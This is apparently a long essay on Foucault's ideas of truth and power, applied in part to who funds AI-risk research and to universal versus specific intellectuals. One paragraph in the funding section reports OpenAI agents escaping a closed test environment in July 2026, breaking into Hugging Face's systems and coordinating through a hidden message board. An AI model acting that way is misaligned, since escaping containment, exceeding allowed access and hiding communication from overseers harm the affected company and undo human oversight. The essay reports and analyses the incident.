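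Ariano worries instead that putting all the politics into the "therefore" of "it is true that I am a delinquent, therefore I submit" makes science neutral again and separates the knowledge and power that Foucault had worked to join. Foucault also argued that regimes generate both the games and the things the games are about. Prisons and the experts who worked in them produced "the delinquent" as a type of person about whom there could be a science, and this had to happen before anyone could say "it is true that I am a delinquent". Ariano suspects that the separation appeals partly because it makes Foucault acceptable to philosophers with a more realist view of science.

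Ariano seems right about Foucault, but his point undermines the idea of truth less than it may appear to. Money exists only because people treat it as money, yet the claim that a given wallet holds ten euros is still true or false. Similarly, prisons and experts may have created the category of the delinquent, but a statement about how many delinquents return to prison can still be false.

### Does the critic have anywhere to stand?

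In the 1980s, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas pressed the best-known objection to Foucault: if all truth depends on power, the critic has no basis for criticism. For example, a historian might argue that asylum doctors owed their authority to the practice of confinement. Her claim also comes from an institution with its own rules and rewards, so why believe her over the doctors? And if she adds that the doctors dominated their patients, on what basis can she say that this was wrong? These two problems need separate answers. In Ariano's summary of the debate, Taylor was more concerned with knowledge, while Habermas, like the American philosopher Nancy Fraser, was more concerned with the missing moral standard.

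The distinction between games and regimes of truth helps a good deal with the claim that knowledge depends on power. The claim can mean that power makes a statement true or that power explains why people defer to it, and Foucault needs only the second meaning. Other historians can check in the archives whether authorities locked up the mad before doctors had a theory of madness. Universities and publishers affect whether anybody reads the answer, but not what happened in the seventeenth century.

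Foucault denied that knowledge and power were the same thing. Lorenzini and Tiisala (2023), in *The architectonic of Foucault's critique*, quote his reply: "If they were identical, I would not have to study them". They add that talk of a "politics of truth" would be pointless if truth were simply power. This makes his intention clear but doesn't answer Taylor, because one thing can depend completely on others without being identical to them, as a shadow's shape depends on the object and the light. To rule out that kind of dependence, Foucault has to allow that something besides power determines which statements are true.

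In the 1979 lecture, Foucault seems to separate whether a claim is true from why people accept it. He remarks that nineteenth-century doctors said many stupid things about sex, and he refuses to argue that psychiatry is oppressive because it is false, or because it is true. But in the same passage he says that we recognise the stupidity on the basis of a regime of veridiction, and Taylor could reasonably ask whether our rules are better than the old doctors' or just the ones we happen to have. Separating the game of truth from the regime of truth doesn't answer this, because truth would then be independent of power but still relative to the rules of a game.

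Foucault's best answer is his 1970 example of Mendel, who was right even though he broke the prevailing rules of biology. Foucault never explained how this was possible, so a critic who follows him has to take her standards of evidence from history or biology rather than from his theory. Historians and biologists do have such standards, which is enough to meet the objection about knowledge, but having to rely on them makes his account of truth less complete than he sometimes made it sound.

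Lorenzini and Tiisala also deny that a critic must stand outside power before she can speak. In a 1978 lecture, *What Is Critique?*, Foucault described two questions that a critic claims the right to ask: what power people gain over others when a statement is accepted as true, and whether the claims that those in power rely on are true. In the courtroom, the first question would be why an accurate account of a man's character should decide how long he stays in prison. The second would be what evidence the court has that psychiatrists can tell who will be dangerous. A defendant's lawyer can ask both from inside the system, and the second has no force unless some answers are truer than others. Foucault's late interest in *parrhesia*, the Greek word for speaking the truth at some risk to oneself, fits this view, because in parrhesia truth-telling works against authority.

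Habermas's complaint is harder to answer. As Ariano reports it, Lorenzini's reply is that Foucault's histories have a moral force of their own and need no universal principle. They recover a long record of people who refused to be governed in a certain way, and they invite readers to see themselves as part of the same "we". But the record doesn't show which refusals deserve support. The campaigners for intelligent design in Dover also refused to be governed by an official truth, so a reader who wants to side with the hormone patients and not with the school board will need a reason from outside the history of refusal.

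In a more cautious passage from his lecture of 30 January 1980, which Lorenzini uses as the epigraph to his 2010 article, Foucault said he was not aiming at a society without power relations. He proposed to start from the idea that no power is automatically acceptable, and then to question every form in which people do accept it. A criminal trial similarly starts by presuming the defendant innocent, without implying that all defendants are. But a court also has a standard for deciding when the prosecution has proved its case, and Foucault offers none for deciding when a form of power is justified.

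Foucault's own argument makes the omission hard to excuse. If a statement's truth never obliges anyone to submit, it follows that nobody has to resist just because his histories are true. A reader could accept everything he wrote about confession and go on confessing. If she stops, it will be because of a view about how people ought to treat one another, which she will have to get from somewhere else.

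## The political economy of truth and who pays for claims about AI risk

Foucault's "political economy" of truth, from 1976, is about where a modern society gets its truths, whereas by 1980 he was asking why an individual accepts a truth. *Truth and Power* lists five traits of this political economy in one sentence, with hardly any examples. Research on AI risk is a good place to try out these traits, because a few funders pay for much of it and some publish their grants.

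### Foucault's five traits

Foucault lists five traits of the political economy of truth in "societies like ours", and a new medicine illustrates them. Truth centres on scientific discourse and the institutions that produce it, and nobody will take a manufacturer's word that a pill works without a clinical trial. Truth is also in constant economic and political demand. The manufacturer needs a result to sell the pill, and a health ministry needs one to decide whether to buy it. Truth circulates widely through education and the media, which carry the result to medical students and newspaper readers. A few large political and economic "apparatuses", among which he names the university, the army, writing and the media, control most of its production. Lastly, people fight over truth, as patients and manufacturers do over side effects.

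It's unclear how literally Foucault meant "economy". He put "political economy" in quotation marks, and elsewhere in the interview he uses a new "economy" of power to mean techniques of control that reach everyone with little waste, a sense that has little to do with money. He also believed that much the same regime of truth operated in the socialist countries, though he left open whether it did in China because he knew little about it. So he can't have meant only a market in which private buyers pay for knowledge.

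The demand for truth is still literal, since somebody pays the researchers. A rich institution that preferred not to know would be evidence against a general demand for truth. One example would be a manufacturer that dropped a study once the side effects began to look bad. If such cases are common, the demand extends only to truths that somebody with money or power wants.

Control by a few apparatuses is also literal, and it's the easiest trait to test because you can count the producers and their shares. A field would lack this trait if hundreds of independent bodies did the work and none of them could keep a claim from appearing. Oddly, Foucault calls the apparatuses "political and economic", but his list includes no kind of private company unless publishers and broadcasters count.

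Foucault's description of truth as something consumed is mostly metaphorical. People buy newspapers, but a reader doesn't use up a fact as he would a loaf of bread. Important knowledge that stays in a small circle, such as a military secret, would be evidence against his claim that truth circulates widely, and he partly concedes this by mentioning "certain strict limitations".

The scientific form is economic only in the way a currency is, in that people put their claims into it so that strangers will accept them. Weir's mundane and symbolic truths already count against it as a description of all truth, and so would a powerful institution that acted on a claim before any science supported it. Struggle belongs to the "political" half of the phrase. This trait must concern only truths on which something people value depends, because most of what is in a chemistry textbook, such as the boiling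 point of ethanol, causes no political struggle.

### Paying for experts who did not exist yet

Much of the early money for research on AI risk came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with their donations and careers, and use scientific evidence to choose where to give. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, compared how the movement's members used expertise in three causes: tropical diseases, meat grown from animal cells, and AI safety (research to prevent harm from advanced AI). They combined three projects they had begun separately. For AI, they used documents and 46 interviews from 2016 to 2021 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London, and added 15 interviews for the article.

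Effective altruists typically rank causes by importance, tractability (whether more effort would help) and neglectedness (how little others are doing). They could measure the effects of treating tropical diseases, and those measurements could turn out to be wrong. In 2012 the group Giving What We Can revised its estimate of what deworming pills achieve per dollar, after a British charity found significant errors in the figures it used.

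There were no such numbers for AI safety. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend a grant to what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. He shared many of its most controversial views but knew little about AI research, so he looked at what people who ought to know thought of the institute. Few of them explicitly endorsed it.

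By 2015 Karnofsky's organisation, later called Open Philanthropy, had reversed its decision. It had held informal discussions with researchers and investors who were publicly worried about global catastrophes. Karnofsky had also been struck by an open letter on AI and by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He now concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about them than Bostrom or MIRI's staff.

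Karnofsky had changed his mind about who was entitled to say what is true, which is one of the five parts of a regime of truth, and funding followed. By Taillandier and colleagues' count, Open Philanthropy directed more than $270 million to safety-focused AI research between 2016 and 2023, including $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and $14 million to MIRI. In their account, the movement saw its main challenge as producing the missing academic expertise.

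So a large funder acted first and paid for the science afterwards, which goes against the idea that powerful people act on a claim only once it has a scientific form. But the funder still chose to fund science. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces how philosophers' scenarios became technical problems. For instance, the fear that nobody could supervise a superintelligent machine became research on "scalable oversight", or how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

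Karnofsky's reasoning is defensible, because a new danger has no established science, and funders who wait for one will never pay anyone to start it. But it would also let a funder dismiss every expert who disagreed, by ruling that their expertise was in something else.

Funding had also discouraged work on AI safety. A computer science professor told the researchers that he might spend more time on it if he were a better person, but that he would then stop getting funding and could not support as many students. Anyone who argues that philanthropists' money established AI risk in computer science should also consider the grants that had kept it out.

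### The community that grew up around the money

In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping groups in AI safety now form one "epistemic community", whose members share values and methods of producing knowledge. Its foundations include effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. The article appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the internet studies journal *First Monday*.

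They picked four sites where the community makes and spreads its ideas, and described what people do there. An abstract of the work from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, lists the sites as online community-building (web forums and careers advice), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The article opens with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads papers on AI safety that other members have posted. Each activity leads to the next, and she never has to leave the community to find a book, a job or a reader.

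Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that money prompted the study she and her colleagues began in 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried was then putting wealth from his cryptocurrency exchange FTX into a philanthropy called the Future Fund. Some of the money released computer science professors from teaching for a semester, and they saw it as just another grant. Ahmed also recalled being asked at a talk whether the community disclosed its funding, as tobacco-funded researchers must. She answered that the norm was closer to the opposite. On the forums, she said, members had advised one another not to mention a project's link to effective altruism.

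She and her colleagues conclude that FTX's money strengthened the community, and that its members are now so widely spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations that their ideas will keep reaching the global debate. There is some sign of this in Washington, where a bipartisan Senate group's plan for AI policy includes a section on guarding against AI risks. Frazier (2024) points to that section in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, but as the title indicates, he does not treat it as proof of the community's influence.

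They also call an understanding of this culture "crucial" to evaluating the community's claims, which goes too far. It can help a reader decide which claims to double-check, but it can't replace the checking. They chose not to examine parallel communities in any depth. Cancer researchers also have conferences, careers advisers and prizes, so without that comparison the study can't show that AI safety is unusually closed or dependent on its donors.

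Ahmed had asked her co-authors what their study would be worth if the whole community dissolved within a year. The bankruptcy of FTX, one of the community's large donors, provided a rough test in late 2022. The community grew instead, so its ideas evidently didn't depend on that one fortune, though other large donors stayed.

The community is also not fully united. A researcher at Open Philanthropy told Taillandier and colleagues that there was "a little bit of a disconnect" between leaders drawn to existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) and the rest of the movement. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024, found them more divided on important questions than an outsider might expect.

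### Who pays in 2026

The sums are now much larger. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, lists thirteen funders, including Manifund itself, which is a small one. It warns that many of its figures are best guesses, and that some money appears twice because funders give to one another. The table shows the six funders that expect to give the most in 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | About the money |
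|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409m | $1bn | Mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Mostly from wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | A Swiss non-profit that seeks no donations |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m | More than a dozen donors; takes nothing from major AI companies or their employees |
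| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz |

The entries for 2025 total about $570 million, and Coefficient gave more than 70 per cent of it. For 2026 the total is about $1.85 billion, and Coefficient's share falls to a little over half. That share may be too high, because the $1 billion counted for Coefficient is its allocation to catastrophic risks in general.

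On these figures, Foucault was right about control by a few apparatuses, although he did not list private philanthropy among them. Counting organisations understates the concentration because one donor can fund several. Moskovitz is funding $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he also gives to Lightcone Commons, a newer pooled scheme. An applicant whom Coefficient turns down can still apply to both, and different people will judge the application, but some of the money also comes from Moskovitz.

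Companies pay as well. OpenAI has run its own grants for research on controlling superhuman AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The backers haven't published how much each contributed, so outsiders can't tell how much of a grant from this government-run fund is company money.

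Computing power matters as much as money. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* notes that, less than a decade ago, a university lab could afford the handful of graphics processors needed to train a language model. Academics who want to study the most capable models now depend on the companies that build them for access, and those companies set the terms.

More money may come from the same companies. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together hold roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If they paid out a tenth each year, they would give $37 billion a year to causes of every kind. TNW concludes that the budget for checking on AI companies would then rise and fall with the companies' value.

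In October 2026, Coefficient said that by default it would keep no stake in the AI companies it invests in and would donate the shares to a malaria charity, so that its funding of AI policy stays independent of any financial interest in them. This removes one motive for treating a company leniently, but it does nothing about donors whose fortunes consist of AI shares.

### Does the money decide the answers?

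The people in these studies can reply that funding explains why somebody asks whether an AI system could escape human control, but that what they find depends on the evidence. One of Taillandier and colleagues' interviewees hoped that effective altruists were "following the evidence wherever it leads us" rather than the fad of some cult.

The first half of the reply has good support. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which gathers expert views on human research in AI safety and ethics, notes that past grants went mainly to technical work. A computational paper can cost less than a thousand dollars, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. A funder with no preference between them would still get far more papers about models than about people.

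People fight over this, as Foucault's last trait would predict. Researchers in AI ethics, who mostly study harms that AI already causes, complain that speculation about extinction takes money and attention from their work. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* presents a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers and shows that authors in AI safety and AI ethics collaborate mostly within their own field.

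Burrell and Metcalf (2024), in *Introduction for the special issue*, go further, arguing that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what computer scientists can publish. They told Hendrix that reviewers elsewhere had discouraged several of their contributors from writing about power. But Burrell had looked for papers that had not found a publisher, and contributors to such a collection will always have complaints about reviewers, some of them justified.

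The second half of the reply, that the answers are independent of the money, is harder to establish. In its favour, funders have sometimes paid people to disagree with them. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, the FTX philanthropy said that others had not scrutinised its judgements about AI enough, and that a good argument against them could lead it to redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. The fund dissolved after FTX's bankruptcy, so nobody found out whether it would have moved the money.

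There is also evidence on the other side. In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote a paper criticising the methods of existential risk studies. People discouraged them from publishing it, and they worried about their funding. The forum post *Democratising Risk*, which gives the critics' account, calls for breaking up the big funders and relying less on technology billionaires. In October 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant because of the recipient's public statements, which it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". A funder may have good reasons for this, but other applicants will notice that they can lose a grant over what they say in public.

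Funding could change the balance of expert opinion even if no funder pressured anyone. Suppose there are 100 capable researchers, 50 of whom think the risk from AI is high and 50 of whom think it is low. The worried ones are keener to work on it, so a funder ends up supporting 40 of them and 10 of the others. Nobody has changed their mind or distorted a result, yet 80 per cent of the experts in a survey of the funded field would be worried, compared with 50 per cent of the original group.

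This doesn't mean that the 40 are mistaken. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) observes that the technology sector has backed existential risk studies, and that scholars in the field prefer hypothetical AI dangers to calamities with plenty of data. Both points concern who studies which questions. He disputes the content on other grounds, arguing that Bostrom describes how a superintelligent program might take over the world without explaining how it would come to exist. The strength of that objection doesn't depend on who funded Bostrom's research.

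In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate, including Redwood Research, a non-profit that had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient the previous November. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI with two researchers from the evaluation group METR. The resulting report described agents coordinating through a hidden message board before they reached systems outside the test environment.

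Philanthropy made it possible to answer the question here, because somebody had to pay for a team with the right skills before anyone knew there would be a breach. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, defends the arrangement by arguing that government moves more slowly and by saying of the AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves".

It's much less clear that the money determined the findings. The agents had broken into another company's systems, and no grant could change that. The interests also conflict, so knowing who paid doesn't tell you which way to expect a bias. A funder that already thinks AI is dangerous might welcome an alarming report, while OpenAI, which controlled the premises, would presumably have liked a mild one. The funder's choice of team could make more difference where the investigators had to judge how much the episode matters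 for future systems, since people who study AI control for a living may consider it more important than others would.

A second team with different funders could check those judgements, but such checks seem to be rare in the field. Navaie (*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, 2026) examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and because the sample was so small, the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as 28 per cent.

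## The universal and the specific intellectual

AI risk researchers depend on a few large funders for money and on companies for access to models. In *Truth and Power*, Foucault treats dependence of this kind as normal for a modern expert. After listing the five traits of the political economy of truth, he asks what someone working inside it can do politically.

His answer relies on a contrast between two kinds of intellectual. He uses "intellectual" in a political sense, for someone who brings knowledge, competence and a relation to truth into political struggles. A chemist who keeps out of politics is not an intellectual in this sense, however learned she is.

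The **universal intellectual** speaks as the conscience of everyone. Foucault writes that left-wing intellectuals spoke for a long time as masters of "truth and justice", and that the public accepted their right to do so. He thought the idea came from a worn-out Marxism, in which the workers' place in history makes their cause the cause of humanity. The workers are barely conscious of this, so the intellectual presents himself as someone who is and who can put it into words. He earns this role by his moral and political choices and needs no specialist knowledge.

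The **specific intellectual** acts from the place where his work or life has put him. Foucault's examples are housing, the hospital, the asylum, the laboratory, the university, and family and sexual relations. Levine, in *Foucault the engaged scholar*, adds that the universal intellectual works alone and addresses everyone, while the specific intellectual works in an institution where knowledge and power meet. This description fits most of Foucault's examples, but family and sexual relations are not professional posts. Foucault at first included anyone with first-hand experience, then narrowed the idea to experts as he went on.

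Suppose a hospital doctor notices that patients from one block of flats keep coming in with the same lung complaint. The doctor can name the building and its landlord, whereas a novelist might write movingly against bad housing in general. Foucault thought that work like the doctor's brought intellectuals closer to ordinary people, because they dealt with everyday problems and often faced the same opponents as ordinary people did, such as property speculators, the police or multinational companies.

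The shift to the specific intellectual also changed who counted as an intellectual. The writer had been the model, while technicians, magistrates and teachers were seen as competent servants of the state or of capital. Now a magistrate and a psychiatrist, or a laboratory technician and a sociologist, could support each other directly. Universities mattered more as a result, since nearly all these people had passed through one. Foucault was rude about the writers who resisted, calling the elaborate theories of writing of the 1960s a swansong and saying that they had led to "mediocre literary products". Godin points out in *Michel Foucault et la figure de l'intellectuel spécifique* that Foucault had himself written a good deal about literature in the first half of that decade.

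### Voltaire, Darwin and Zola

Foucault traces the universal and the specific intellectual to different ancestors. The universal intellectual descends from the man of law, who opposed despotism and the arrogance of wealth by appealing to a justice that binds everybody, and Voltaire is the prototype. The sociologist Gisèle Sapiro (2011), in *Modelos de intervención política de los intelectuales. El caso francés*, dates the figure to Voltaire's part in the Calas affair. Judges in Toulouse had sentenced Jean Calas, a Protestant merchant, to death in 1762 for murdering his son, and Voltaire campaigned until a royal court cleared Calas's name three years later. Voltaire held no legal office and was attacking people who did. Foucault allows for this when he says that such a man appeals to an ideal law "if necessary against the legal professions themselves".

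In Foucault's account, this man of law became the great writer, who expresses values that everyone can recognise as their own. Foucault doesn't explain this change, but Sapiro offers a reason. Napoleon's Empire had made French professors into state employees, so nineteenth-century writers could present themselves as free by contrast, with an authority that came from their readers. She compares the writers to prophets, who speak in their own name, and the professors to priests, whose institution appoints and pays them.

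The specific intellectual descends from the *savant*, or learned expert. Foucault first sees this figure in Darwin, or rather in the evolutionists who came after Darwin, who entered political arguments in the name of what he calls a "local" scientific truth. The theory of evolution is about how species change, but people used it in disputes about socialism, crime, mental illness and eugenics. Foucault calls these effects "highly ambiguous", so he does not idealize the expert. He adds that physicists re-entered political debate around 1900, and that the arguments between theorists of socialism and of relativity were of "capital importance". He doesn't say what those arguments were, and he acknowledges that this history needs closer study.

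The novelist Émile Zola belongs mostly to the first line of descent. On 13 January 1898 the newspaper *L'Aurore* printed his open letter to the French president, Félix Faure, defending Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish army officer whom a military court had wrongly convicted of spying for Germany. The next day the paper published a collective protest, the Manifesto of the Intellectuals. Tverdota and Janvier date the concept of the "intellectual" to this manifesto. According to Sapiro, Dreyfus's opponents first used the noun as an insult, and his defenders then adopted it.

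Foucault calls Zola the typical universal intellectual, a "militant of equity". But he also says that Zola weighed down his writing with evolutionism and the medical classification of diseases, which Zola took for science and understood badly. Zola was therefore a mixed case, since he borrowed the savant's authority without having the savant's knowledge. Foucault thought this borrowing had doubtful political effects but gave no example. There is one in *Germinal*, Zola's novel about a miners' strike. Zola sides with the miners, but the hero who leads the strike has inherited from a line of drunkards an urge to kill when he drinks, which an employer could use to discredit the strikers. In a 1978 interview that Godin quotes, Foucault also said that Zola did not write *Germinal* as a miner.

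Savants also borrowed from the universal intellectual, which makes the two lines harder to keep apart. Many of Dreyfus's defenders were scholars. Sapiro discusses Émile Duclaux, the director of the Pasteur Institute, and the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who both defended scholars' interventions in the affair. Durkheim explained that he and his colleagues had acted more as men than as specialists, though he claimed one professional advantage, that scientific method had trained them to withhold judgement until they knew enough. They were savants by trade who spoke for truth in general. The critic Ferdinand Brunetière, on the other side, complained that they were speaking with authority on matters outside their competence, which is close to Foucault's complaint about Zola.

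The terms "universal intellectual" and "specific intellectual" therefore describe what someone is doing on a given occasion better than they describe types of person. Dartigues (2014), in *Une généalogie de l'intellectuel spécifique*, advises readers not to take Foucault's category too seriously, which seems right as a matter of history.

### What changed after 1945

Foucault thought that the specific intellectual emerged properly only after the Second World War, although he described experts as "in the wings" since the late nineteenth century. By then, science and technology had become part of the economy and of military strategy. A few specialists, working for or against the state, now had the power to benefit life or irrevocably destroy it. Foucault names the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as the probable point of transition. He called the great writer a "rhapsodist of the eternal" and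 the expert who took over the writer's prestige a "strategist of life and death".

This explains why the writer lost influence. The Dreyfus case was largely about who had written a document and whether the army had lied about it, and an intelligent novelist could learn the facts in a few weeks. He could not work out in the same way how much radiation a leaking reactor would release. He could still say that poisoning people is wrong, but hardly anyone disputes that, and the argument is usually about whether the reactor is safe.

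The date fits France less well. Jean-Paul Sartre, the philosopher and novelist whom Sapiro regards as the high point of the universal intellectual, was at the peak of his influence just after 1945. In a 1965 lecture quoted by Godin, Sartre approvingly described intellectuals as people who gain some fame through intellectual work and then "abuse" it to leave their field and criticise society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michel Foucault* presents Foucault as rejecting Sartre's role. But when an interviewer asked in 1978 whether Sartre was the perfect example of the universal intellectual, Foucault declined to criticise him and named Zola instead.

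Sapiro agrees that the specific intellectual existed earlier, but thinks the figure became socially significant in France only during the Algerian War (1954–1962), and above all after the student and worker revolt of May 1968. Governments of the Fifth Republic, founded in 1958, were asking economists, town planners and sociologists to help them plan, and she sees the specific intellectual as partly a reaction against such experts. Pierre Naville, a Marxist sociologist of work, had already preferred specialists in the mid-1950s, when he argued against Sartre that the engineer, doctor or accountant who does his job was a better model than the committed writer.

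Sapiro's distinction between the expert and the specific intellectual fills a gap in Foucault's account. He derives the specific intellectual from "the savant or expert" but never quite says how they differ. For Sapiro, both use specialist knowledge, but the expert answers questions that officials have set and is supposed to be neutral, while the specific intellectual criticises and has a say in what the questions are. The same person can do both. For example, an economist who advises a ministry on rents may also publish an article arguing that the ministry measures homelessness wrongly.

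### Three ways to dismiss an expert

Foucault thought the specific intellectual would become more important because of the political responsibilities he has to accept "willy-nilly, as a nuclear scientist, computer expert, pharmacologist, etc." He said nothing more about the computer expert, a description that would now cover researchers at AI companies. He warned that dismissing such people politically would be a "dangerous error", and he answered three reasons for doing so, which are easiest to follow using the pharmacologist as an example.

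Foucault argues that specialist matters such as drug research concern the masses, both because people are already aware of them and because people are implicated in them anyway. The second reason is stronger, since patients take the pills whether or not they know about a side effect. Often they don't know, which is why the pharmacologist matters.

Foucault also accepts that the specific intellectual serves the state or capital, but he argues that this shows how strategic her position is, so it is no reason to discount her. A pharmacologist at a drug company, for example, has seen the trial data and knows which results the company left out of its report. An outside critic with a cleaner conscience has not seen the data. Foucault does not discuss here the drawback that the company can fire her or make her sign a nondisclosure agreement, which gives her a reason to keep quiet about what she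 knows.

The last charge against the specific intellectual is that she spreads a scientific ideology, such as the belief that every unhappiness has a chemical cure. Foucault replies that this isn't always true, and that it matters less than "the effects proper to true discourses". If she reports that a drug damages the liver and the regulator accepts her finding, the drug comes off the market whatever she believes about unhappiness, so a critic who looks only at her beliefs will miss most of her work's effects on other people.

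### Who speaks for whom

Four years earlier, Foucault had been far less interested in what experts know. In *Intellectuals and Power*, a 1972 conversation, he and his ally, the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, discuss what is left for intellectuals to do once people can speak for themselves. Foucault said that intellectuals had recently learned that the masses could do without them. The masses "know perfectly well what's going on", often know better than intellectuals do, and say so convincingly, but they aren't heard because a system of power blocks and discredits what they say. He argued that intellectuals are part of that system, and so is the idea that they are the people's conscience. Their task is therefore to fight the forms of power in which they are "both instrument and object".

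Deleuze credited Foucault with being the first to teach "the indignity of speaking for others", a phrase often misattributed to Foucault himself. Deleuze was referring to Foucault's campaign on behalf of prisoners, which aimed to create conditions in which they could speak. Foucault agreed that when prisoners did speak, they had their own theory of prison and punishment. He recalled a woman who told him that she had been punished in prison, at the age of forty, by being made to eat stale bread. The humiliation is clear without a philosopher's explanation. Foucault was relaying her story for her, but he kept to what she had said.

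Foucault saw speaking up as already part of the struggle. When a prison doctor or an inmate says publicly who did what, they briefly take from the prison the power to decide what people hear about it. He thought the obstacle was secrecy rather than ignorance.

The claim that people know their own situation is convincing for a problem like stale bread, but less so for harms that nobody can see. A factory worker knows how thick the dust is and which foreman turns off the fans, but not whether the dust will cause cancer in twenty years. Somebody has to compare thousands of medical records to find that out. In a title from 1973 that Godin cites, Foucault called the intellectual's knowledge "partial" in relation to the workers'. The workers' knowledge is also partial in relation to the intellectual's, and by 1976 Foucault was describing people, such as nuclear scientists and pharmacologists, who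 know things that those affected cannot find out alone.

People can also know their situation and still not resist it. In the same conversation, Foucault said that under fascism the masses had wanted certain people to hold power, even though those people would use it against them. An intellectual who only passes on what people say will sometimes pass on their support for such rulers.

### What makes a local struggle general

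If each specialist fights only within his own field, something has to connect these struggles, or they remain a series of trade disputes. The universal intellectual did not face this problem because he spoke for humanity. In 1972 Foucault argued that the struggles begun by women, prisoners, conscripts, homosexuals and hospital patients were connected because they all opposed parts of one system of power. He explicitly denied that a theory could unite them as "truth".

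In 1976 he gave a different answer, by way of three respects in which an intellectual's position is specific:

- his class position, whether he is a "petty-bourgeois in the service of capitalism" or an "organic" intellectual of the proletariat, a term from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci for one who is tied to a class and speaks for it;
- his conditions of life and work, such as his field of research, his place in a laboratory, and the demands that he accepts or resists there;
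- the politics of truth in his society.

Foucault says that only the politics of truth can give a local struggle effects that are "not simply professional or sectoral". He doesn't spell out why, but the French court psychiatrist from the earlier sections can illustrate a possible reason. She is a salaried professional (her class position) with too many reports to write for too little money (a condition of her work). If she and her colleagues win higher fees, that improves their lives but not the defendants'.

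Now suppose she announces that nobody in her profession can reliably tell who will be dangerous in ten years. She is still talking about her own job, but courts all over France ask psychiatrists that question and rely on the answers because they accept psychiatry as a science. If judges take her seriously, they will have to change how they treat many defendants she will never meet. Her local dispute has become general because she is attacking a rule that courts follow throughout the country.

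A Marxist could object that class is general too, and that a strike over pay can stop a whole country. That is true, so Foucault's "only" is too strong if he meant it to cover every kind of struggle. It is easier to defend as a claim about experts. Psychiatrists who strike are acting as employees, as bus drivers do, but they draw on their expertise when they dispute what a psychiatric report can prove.

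The point also depends on a condition that Foucault leaves unstated, which is that the dispute spreads only as far as people share the rule. If every court had its own view of psychiatry, the psychiatrist's success in one would have little effect in the others. And many disputes about scientific method, such as how to date a piece of pottery, change a rule that everyone in a field follows but matter little to anyone outside it.

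Foucault says that the fight is over the status of truth and its economic and political role, not "on behalf" of the truth. The intellectual's main problem is therefore to find out whether a "new politics of truth" is possible, rather than to correct people's false ideas or make sure that her own science comes with the right politics. This new politics would separate the power of truth from the "forms of hegemony", or kinds of domination, within which it now works. Foucault never describes what it would look like. For the psychiatrist, it might mean that defendants could commission their own reports, or that courts would ask how often past predictions had come true.

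### Refusing to be a prophet

In the interviews of his last years, Foucault talked less about the expert's position and more about what an intellectual should refuse to do. Interviewers still treated him as a universal intellectual. In 1982 Stephen Riggins asked whether he felt responsible as a "seer", since so many people expected him to tell them the deep truth about the world. "I never behave like a prophet", Foucault answered. "My books don't tell people what to do" (quoted in Hendricks 2000, *Foucault's Prophecy*). In 1980 he had tried to escape the role by giving an interview to *Le Monde* anonymously, as "the masked philosopher". In an interview in 1984, the year he died, he still accepted the name of intellectual, though he remarked that the word seemed to make some people feel sick. Godin reports that in the same interview he described the intellectual's task as being able to detach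 himself from himself, by which he meant being ready to give up what he had thought before.

Hendricks collects Foucault's reasons for refusing to prophesy. People involved in a struggle usually know better than an outsider what will work. They also bear the risk, so whether a revolution is worth it is a question for those willing to die in it. Foucault also asked people to remember the plans intellectuals had drawn up over the past two centuries, and what had come of them.

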